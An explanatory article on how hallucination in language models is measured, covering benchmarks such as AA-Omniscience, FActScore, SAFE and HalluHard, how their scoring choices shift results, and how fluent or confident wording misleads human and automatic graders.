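Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a harder test in November 2025. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer from memory.

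An automated agent running on GPT-5 drew the questions from professional and academic sources. It revised ambiguous questions, so that "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed questions that tested knowledge of one document rather than of the subject, such as one asking when the documentation for a version of the programming language Python was last modified. The agent makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its wording may suit GPT-5 and related models. All the questions are in English, and many sources come from English-speaking countries.

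The models answer without search or other tools. They are instructed to give only the answer and told that saying "I don't know" is better than being wrong. A second model assigns one of four grades. For a question about the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, where the key is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know but suggests two possible names, the reply counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right.

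Grading even short numerical answers requires judgment. Under the grader's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the key is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key is 28. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more than the other models they tried did.

The test produces two main measures besides accuracy:

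- index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The index runs from −100 to 100. Its error penalty is 1, so the threshold for answering is 50%, but the prompt does not state this threshold. A model that declined whenever it was less than 80% sure would follow its instructions but lose points. The open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues are meant to solve this problem.

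At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, ahead of one that never answered.

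The index barely changed across ten runs of the test on a sample of models, so the published results come from a single run. A stable index does not show that a model answers each question the same way every time, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

Among open-weight models, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Greater size seems to help a model store more obscure facts without making it much better at identifying which ones it lacks.

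### What a hallucination rate is a share of

OpenAI's GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning, and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly at launch, leaving 61 of every 100 without a correct answer. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to about 49 of those 61. Grok 4 had a rate of 64%, or about 39 wrong answers. The comparison is fair because the two models had the same accuracy, and Grok 4 made fewer false statements.

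The rate can mislead when accuracy differs. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct answers:

| Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Selective accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 30/40 = 75% | 67% | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40/80 = 50% | 33% | −20 |

The model with the lower hallucination rate gives more false answers and is much less likely to be right when it answers. The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so a knowledgeable model can have a high rate by guessing on the few questions it doesn't know.

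This happened with real models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro joined the ranking soon after launch, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the model had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The following table gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate. Its selective accuracy excludes partially correct answers.

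| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 88% | 56% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | 42% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest hallucination rate in the table and also the highest selective accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was lowest on both measures. It made the fewest false statements because it declined most of the questions, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be correct than GPT-5's.

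Each measure suits a different purpose. A developer who plans to send hard questions to a search tool needs a model that declines when it lacks the answer, and the hallucination rate measures this well. Jackson and colleagues recommend Haiku for such systems. Someone reading an answer wants to know how likely it is to be true, which selective accuracy measures. A regulator concerned with the total number of falsehoods would count wrong answers per 100 questions. Any of these measures could reasonably appear in a headline as "the hallucination rate".

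Journalists do confuse the share of all questions on which a model hallucinates with the share of its responses that were hallucinations among those that were not correct. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that the best model in a Stanford report, a version of Grok, hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions in AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis's April 2026 ranking lists a Grok 4.20 model at 22%, but as a share of the responses that were not correct, so the share of all questions must have been lower.

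### Version 1.1 and the standings in November 2026

The best index on the original test rose from 4.8 at launch to 13 when Gemini 3 Pro joined the ranking, and to 33 by March 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. It also now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one because the easy questions are gone.

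At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders, with the index renamed the "net score":

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy (best setting of each model) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | – |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

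Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 68 right, and its net score of 46 implies that it gets 22 wrong. Carbon's full answers are right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1.

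Carbon's lead depends on the size of the error penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer were half a point, as Jackson and colleagues suggested for a future version, Fable 5.1 would score 57 and Carbon about 56. On this evidence, Fable 5.1 is the better choice for anyone who thinks an error does less harm than that penalty implies, and Carbon is better by a wide margin if errors do much more harm.

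Voss's headline gives a figure of 4.2% for Carbon, but Artificial Analysis gives 11%. The 4.2% may be a share of all questions, since Carbon answered between 4% and 5% of them incorrectly. It may instead be the rate for Gemini 4 Argon, which rounds to 4%. It could also be a new measurement of Carbon, since Voss cites an update of 7 November. Unless Artificial Analysis confirms such a measurement, 11% is the better figure for Carbon's hallucination rate.

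Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) likewise calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. Carbon has the highest net score. Argon is not among the top three on that score, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The ranking is likely to change soon. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so neither was in the ranking at the start of the month.

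Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models, but replaces the net score with two separate measures. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so it would earn a third of the credit available for the test, even though its net score would be zero. Developers would therefore face different incentives depending on whether they wanted to raise a model's overall ranking or top the AA-Omniscience table.

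### Statements from fact to fiction

All these tests depend on questions with one accepted answer. *TruthEval* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) covers a wider range by using statements instead of questions. Khatun and Brown collected the statements by hand in six categories: facts, conspiracies, controversies, misconceptions, stereotypes and fiction. An evaluator asks a model whether each statement is true and compares the reply with a label.

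Separate results for each category help show why a model fails. A model that rejected every statement would do very well on conspiracies and stereotypes, and only its score on facts would show that it wasn't telling true from false. In *Reliability Check* (2023), an earlier study with statements of this kind, Khatun and Brown found that GPT-3 correctly rejected obvious conspiracies and stereotypes but made mistakes on common misconceptions and controversies. This fits the TruthfulQA results, since misconceptions are the errors that people repeat without noticing.

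Claims about fiction are harder to label than claims about fact. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in the stories but false as history, and a reader usually knows from context which is meant. TruthfulQA marks answers by their literal truth. One question is about a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire, and GPT-3's advice to invite the suspect in and then use a stake counts as false. This strict rule keeps the marking uniform, but it can penalise a model for a playful answer to a question that a person would also take as a joke.

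Disputed questions are even harder to grade with a fixed answer key. Economists disagree about how much minimum wages affect employment, so the best answer to a question about that effect would describe the disagreement. A key with one short answer would either mark that reply wrong or count it as an abstention. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience leave such questions out, so a high score on them is no evidence that a model handles disputed subjects well.

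Facts that change cause a similar problem. Test designers usually fix the date or version in the question, as the AA-Omniscience agent did when it added "decided in 2020" to the question about contract law. The key then stays correct, but the test no longer checks whether a model recognises that its information may be out of date.

A fixed key also can't detect an answer that is true but misleading. Suppose someone asks whether a herbal tea cures colds, and a model replies that most people who drink it recover within ten days. This is true because most colds clear up in that time anyway, but the user will probably conclude that the tea works. TruthfulQA would count the reply as truthful, and its informativeness check would not necessarily catch the problem, since it measures whether an answer is relevant, not what the user will infer from it. To catch such replies, a grader would have to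 judge what a reader is likely to believe afterwards, which a list of correct answers does not show.

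## Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of statements, and an answer key with one line per question cannot grade them. An evaluator could count the whole answer as wrong if it contains any error, as Kalai and colleagues do in their theorems, but that standard gets harsher as answers get longer. If an answer makes 30 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, there is still a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. Researchers therefore usually check the claims separately:

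1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Set aside whatever nobody could check, such as greetings, opinions and expressions of doubt.
3. Look for evidence on each remaining claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Doing all of this by hand is slow, so language models now carry out most of the steps. A bad score can therefore come from a mistake by the checker or a mistake in the answer.

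### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method its usual form. They split biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compared them with Wikipedia. The score is

FActScore = supported claims / all claims in the answer, averaged over the answers the model gives

This measures precision, which is selective accuracy applied to claims instead of questions. The score is averaged over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. A model that gets 10 of 10 claims right in one biography and 20 of 40 in another scores 75%, although only 60% of its claims are right.

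The definition also leaves out questions the model declines to answer. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by abstaining often or by writing fewer facts. They left it to later work to measure recall, which is how much of the wanted information an answer contains.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) added a recall term in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their checker, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), searches Google instead of using a fixed source. A language model rewrites each claim so it makes sense on its own, writes a search query, and uses the short extracts Google returns to write the next query. After five searches, it determines whether the results support the claim.

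A complete list of the facts that an answer could contain rarely exists, so SAFE replaces it with a number K, the number of supported facts that a reader is assumed to want. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

- precision = S / (S + N)
- recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider one answer with five claims, all correct, and another with thirty claims, of which 27 are correct. The short answer has a precision of 100% and the long one 90%. Their combined scores depend on K:

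| Facts the reader wants (K) | F1@K, five claims | F1@K, thirty claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 95% |
| 20 | 40% | 95% |
| 64 | 14% | 57% |

The long answer scores higher whenever the reader wants at least six facts, even though it contains three false statements and the short one contains none. An evaluator who cares only about truthfulness should prefer the short answer, so the recall term makes the score measure usefulness as well as truthfulness.

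Real models show the same reversal. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, on LongFact, the question set that accompanies SAFE. Its F1@64 was 73.5%, against 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. Haiku's figures imply roughly 40 supported claims per answer, well short of the 64 needed for full recall. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 fell to 66.4% when K rose to 178.

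SAFE's procedure adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to each question, which makes it fairer to penalise short answers. But in ordinary use, someone who asks a simple question may not want 64 facts. The recall term also counts supported claims equally, so a model can earn credit for trivia.

### Truth and faithfulness

A claim is true if it agrees with the world and faithful if it agrees with a supplied source. Suppose a company report gives the wrong founding year, and a user asks a model to summarize the report. If the summary repeats that year, the claim is faithful but false. If the model silently corrects the year from memory, the claim is true but no longer faithful, and a user who wants to know what the report contains could reasonably object.

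*A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, scores factual accuracy and faithfulness separately. OpenAI's o3 received 49 out of 100 for avoiding factual errors and 100 for faithfulness, while Grok 4 received 71 and 80. Their overall scores were almost the same, 75 and 76, so the overall score doesn't show how much the models differ in what they get wrong. The faithfulness score also covers formatting errors and ignored instructions, so o3's perfect mark is only partly evidence that it sticks to its sources.

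Claim checkers measure different properties. FActScore uses agreement with Wikipedia as a stand-in for truth, which works only where Wikipedia is correct and detailed enough. SAFE comes closer to measuring truth because it can draw on the whole web. A third approach makes the model cite a source for each claim and then checks that source. A true claim fails this test if the cited source doesn't support it, and a false claim can pass if it accurately reports a mistaken source.

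### HalluHard

By 2025, leading models made few errors on the older tests. OpenAI published hallucination rates of 0.6% to 5.7% for o3, o4-mini and three GPT-5 models on questions from LongFact and FActScore, with web browsing on. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed *HalluHard* to stay difficult even for models with web search.

It has 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. Many concern obscure material. For example, half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite sources within the text.

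To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of these three fields and checked five randomly chosen claims from each answer. Their checker works as follows:

1. A model extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. A second model plans web searches and decides after each one whether it has enough evidence, up to a limit of five.
3. The program fetches the full text of the most promising pages and PDFs and keeps the passages closest to the claim, about 1,500 words in all.
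4. A judging model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, another model with web access takes over.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either test. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but SimpleQA deliberately avoids such facts. Someone who checked only that the paper was real would have missed the error.

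Programming answers rarely cite sources, so a judging model reads the whole answer and looks for invented software packages, functions or settings. One such error is enough to fail the answer. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were:

| Field | Share of | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | claims | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | claims | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | claims | 85.6% | 29.2% |
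| Programming | whole answers | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average of the four | mixed | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of any model in the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, had the second lowest, at 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025, and their successors may well do better.

The 30% average mixes a share of claims with a share of answers, so it does not mean that 30% of claims were wrong. In the three fields with citations, the mean rate for Opus 4.5 fell from 71% to 31% when it could search. Search clearly helped with research and medicine. The rise in programming was about 20 answers out of 600 and may be due to chance.

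### Missing sources and unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues also report, for the research questions, how often the source itself failed the check and how often the claim lacked support. Their figure for lack of support includes the claims with a bad source, since a source that nobody can identify can't support anything. Subtracting these leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not back them up:

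| Model | Source missing or miscited | Real source, no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 45.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 45.2% | 51.6% |

Web search removed most of the bad references for both models. But it barely changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a real source which didn't support them. This is arguably the worse kind of error, because a link to a real paper looks like confirmation.

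Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. GPT-5.2 found research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from sensibly choosing sources it could read, rather than from reading papers more accurately.

The column for bad references overstates how often sources are made up, because the checker rejects a citation if any detail is wrong. It rejected a real physics article because the model gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. This error matters much less than a made-up article, but each counts as one hallucination.

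These rules partly explain why rates on HalluHard are so much higher than those OpenAI published. SAFE accepts a claim if any search result supports it, while HalluHard requires support from the source the model cited. The questions also differ, since LongFact mostly covers well-documented topics. Neither figure shows how often these models make false claims in general.

HalluHard also doesn't measure recall. It checks a fixed number of claims per answer, which Fan and colleagues argue reduces the advantage of saying little. This keeps long answers from dominating the total, but a random sample of five claims only estimates precision, so a model that made five safe claims would beat one that made thirty slightly riskier ones. Claims without a citation are left out of the rate, so a model could also improve its result by citing sources only where it was sure of them.

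In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained considerably more often than in long answers. Models were also more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that models guess about real items because their training data includes a little information about them, whereas it includes nothing about invented ones. Abstaining on questions about invented things is therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain when it doesn't know the answer to a question about something real but obscure.

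### How well the checkers agree with people

Two postgraduates independently checked the claims in ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic checkers with the verdicts the two had agreed on:

| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker with people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
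| An OpenAI model with web search, with people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's checker came closest to human judgments of whether a source supports a claim, which is the harder thing to judge. But its lead over SAFE was only about seven claims out of 120, all from the same ten answers, so the ranking of the three checkers is uncertain. In law, a person reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts and agreed with 86% of those on support. Medicine and programming had no such review, so the accuracy of the verdicts there is less certain.

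With 88% agreement, the share of unsupported claims could be off by about 12 percentage points if every disagreement went in the same direction. The true rate for Opus 4.5 with search, measured at 30%, could then be anywhere from 18% to 42%. The real error is probably smaller because the checker errs both ways. It wrongly rejected a citation to a real appeal court decision because it couldn't confirm the page numbers online, and it wrongly accepted a claim that stretched a trademark ruling into a general rule about puns. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain the 23-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search on research questions.

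*FactAlign* (2024), a project on training models to give more factual long answers, replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia. The two versions' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. *FactAlign* concluded that the change made very little difference. The correlations are reasonable evidence that the two versions rank answers similarly, but they don't show that the versions give the same scores. A checker that found exactly twice as many unsupported claims in every answer would correlate perfectly with the original but double the measured hallucination rate.

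### How to split an answer

The score also depends on the size of the claims. The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel prizes in physics in 1905 and chemistry in 1911" gives the wrong date for the physics prize, which she won in 1903.

| Way of splitting | Correct claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Her birth and each prize, with their dates | 2 of 3 | 67% |
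| Every place, date and prize separately | 5 of 6 | 83% |

The sentence is equally accurate in all of these rows. Finer splitting also raises the number of supported claims, so it increases recall in SAFE unless the evaluator raises K to match. Scores from two teams that use different splitters are not comparable, even if their checkers make no mistakes.

On HalluHard, the extractor found all 120 claims that the two postgraduates had both found, plus seven valid ones that at least one of them had missed, and it made one mistake. This is good evidence that it seldom overlooks claims. But a claim can still have several parts, and it fails if the source omits any one of them. Smaller claims would probably give lower hallucination rates on the same answers.

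*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists the assumptions behind the original score: no one can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. None of these always holds. For example, a wrong dose in a medical answer can hurt someone, while a wrong publication year for a guideline probably won't, but both errors lower the score by the same amount.

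### Vague claims and missing evidence

People disagree about how closely a source has to match a claim. When the two postgraduates disagreed about support, it was mostly because one wanted the claim's specific terms to appear in the source and the other accepted the same idea in different words. The automatic checkers disagreed in a similar way. HalluHard's checker rejected a claim about teaching physics that cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck, because the claim's sample questions for students were not in the book. The OpenAI checker treated those questions as illustrations of her advice and accepted the claim, as the people did.

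A model could also raise its precision by replacing specific claims with vague ones, without knowing anything more. "The drug reduces pain in some patients" is easier to support than a statement of how much it reduces pain and in whom. The recall term wouldn't penalize the vague claims because it counts them as much as specific ones. An evaluator would also need to measure how specific the claims are.

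Missing evidence causes errors in the opposite direction. SAFE uses only the extracts in search results, so it can reject a true claim whose support is deep inside a paper. It rejected one about leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, because the extracts gave only a general description of the cited review. HalluHard's checker fetched the full text and found the passage. In about half of the cases where HalluHard's checker judged support correctly and SAFE did not, SAFE had too little of the source text to judge the claim.

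Some sources are offline, behind a paywall or blocked to automated readers, so a checker can't always read the full text. "Unsupported" can therefore mean that the evidence contradicts the claim or that the checker found no evidence, and only a contradiction shows that the claim is false. The distinction matters most for obscure facts, where models err often and checkers have the least evidence.

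### Errors over several turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns of a conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns. Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256, so copied references probably explain little of any rise in its hallucination rate.

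The follow-up questions may be another cause. The model playing the user has instructions to be specific, and specific questions tend to need more obscure facts. In programming, by contrast, conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one part of it, and the rates fell. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could correct the first answer in half the conversations and then ask the same follow-up questions in both halves. If the rate rose as much in the corrected conversations as in the others, the questions would be the more likely cause.

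Repeated errors also complicate the count. If a model invents a court case in its first answer and relies on it in the next two, a claim-by-claim score may record three hallucinations. Counting all three is reasonable for measuring how much false text a user reads, but an evaluator measuring how often the model invents something new should count the case once.

### True claims that mislead

Like a fixed answer key, claim-by-claim checking can miss true statements that mislead. Suppose a model writes that pain fell by 40% among patients who took a new drug, but leaves out that it fell by 38% among those who took a placebo. Every claim in the answer is true and has a source, so the answer's precision is 100%, but the reader will greatly overestimate the drug's effect. Adding more true claims about the trial would raise the answer's recall under SAFE, even if none of them mentioned the placebo.

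Splitting an answer into claims makes this problem harder to detect, because the checker looks at each claim separately. One remedy is to decide beforehand which facts an adequate answer must include. KnowMT-Bench (2025), another multi-turn test, checks answers for required facts as well as contradictions. This brings back some of the work of writing an answer key, since an expert has to decide which facts are essential for each question.

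## Experiments on graders: how fluency is mistaken for truth

A grader can mistake a well-written answer for a true one. Claim-by-claim checkers reduce this risk by looking for evidence, but many evaluations rely on quicker judgments by a person or a grading model, or on the probability that a model gives to a sentence. Smooth prose, length, common wording, a confident tone and formatting such as bullet points can all affect the resulting scores.

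### The probability of a sentence

Some multiple-choice tests, including a version of TruthfulQA, don't require the model to write anything. The evaluator computes how likely the model is to write each option after the question, and treats the most likely option as the model's answer.

A language model gives probabilities to wordings, and one idea can have many wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Puddle" can then score higher than "whirlpool bath" even though the model gives baths more probability overall. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. They also found that GPT-3 gave "it was 3:30 AM" roughly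 50 times less probability than "it was 3 AM" as a reason for a bar to close.

Length also affects an option's probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token usually lowers it. Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which ranks options by their typical probability per token. Holtzman and colleagues instead propose dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This ratio measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so an unusual wording is less of a disadvantage.

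The following numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token:

| Option | After the question | Per token | After the neutral phrase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |
| A cup of coffee | 0.0016 | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 2 |

The puddle has the highest raw probability, the coffee has the highest length-normalised probability, and the bath ranks first only under the ratio. The coffee scores well per token because "of" and "coffee" are easy to predict from the words before them.

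In practice, none of these methods is always best. The largest GPT-3 had the following accuracy on four tests:

| Test | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

On OpenBookQA, the choice of formula changes the same model's score by 25 points. The ratio was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 datasets for this model, and on a larger share for smaller versions of GPT-3. It did badly on HellaSwag because many wrong options there are strange in themselves, and dividing by an option's general probability removes that clue.

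The evidence that competition between wordings explains these gains is weaker. Holtzman and colleagues reversed one test so that the model scored the same sentence after each possible cause, which removes the competition. Raw probability should then have done better, but the largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, perhaps because the reversed sentences were less natural. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition cannot change the model's choice when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If a model gives 70% to the bath, 20% to the puddle and 10% to everything else, other wordings of "puddle" could add at most 10 points, which would still leave it behind the bath.

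None of the corrections removes imitative falsehoods. If people often answer a question with the same mistake, the question itself makes that mistake more probable, so the mistake scores higher on the ratio.

### People and confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language, and a baseline set had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers and had instructions to look facts up in Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. The share of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals, was:

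| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, even though the researchers found the most there. The crowdworkers found errors in those answers at about one-eleventh of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half of the researchers' rate in the uncertain answers.

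The experiment did not hold the facts fixed. Uncertain answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own ratings are not entirely free of bias, and each of their rates for the five styles is based on about 60 answers at most. The reversed order is still good evidence that tone misled the crowdworkers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

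General impressions also influenced the crowdworkers. They marked more factual errors in an answer when it was shown next to a request it was not written for, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A separate group rated overall quality, and factual errors lowered its ratings much less than refusals did. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Rating how much people like an answer is therefore a poor substitute for checking its facts.

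Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, separated wording from accuracy more cleanly. In their main experiment on style, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers kept the answer to each question the same but varied how much confidence the surrounding text expressed (low, medium or high) and whether it included a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, the median lengths of these three kinds of response were 115, 34 and 9 words.

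Longer explanations made people more confident. The Bayes factor was 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, and over 100 for short explanations compared with none. A Bayes factor of 25 means the data are 25 times as likely if length affects confidence as if it does not, so it measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and those who judged trivia answers were told not to look them up. The result therefore applies best to readers who cannot check what they read.

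Even experts may form a wrong first impression. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Their written judgments looked legally valid at first, even to the examining jury, but often contained serious citation errors, such as invented statutes. This is an observation from one exam, not a controlled experiment, but it fits the other results because only checking the citations would reveal the errors.

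### Word overlap and answer length

Automatic graders are cheaper than people, and the simplest ones compare words. ROUGE-L, which researchers developed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Its score is

2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Researchers often count an answer as correct if it scores at least 30%. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give examples of how this fails:

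| Model's answer | Reference | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | 1813 | 15% | Wrong |
| "Elevation" (something a topographic map shows) | Relief | 0% | Wrong |
| "23 episodes." | 24 episodes. | 50% | Correct |

All three verdicts are mistaken. When the reference is a single word, any answer of six words or more fails automatically.

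The effect on measured accuracy can be large. Janiak and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. ROUGE counted 7.8% of its answers as correct, while GPT-4o mini, which had the reference answers, counted 39.0%. The researchers then added five sample questions with short answers to the prompt, which made the model's answers shorter. The ROUGE figure rose to 20.9%, while GPT-4o mini's fell slightly to 35.8%.

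Word overlap also distorts research on hallucination detectors, which are programs that try to flag false answers without an answer key. A common measure of a detector is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. On the same questions, without the samples in the prompt, three detectors had these results for Mistral:

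| Detector | Correctness judged by ROUGE | Correctness judged by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own answer) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states vary between attempts) | 0.873 | 0.669 |

When answers were graded with ROUGE, measuring answer length beat both of the more sophisticated methods, because ROUGE marks long answers wrong. In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in each answer without adding any information. After four repetitions, a detector's score under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

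The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but this divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. For Llama 3.1, the other model tested, perplexity scored about the same under both graders on average. The distortion probably depends on how wordy a model's answers are.

People reviewed 200 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o mini's grades far more often than with ROUGE's. The researchers included many answers that the two had graded differently, so the review is good evidence about which grader to trust when their grades differ, but it does not show how often either is right overall.

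### Models as graders

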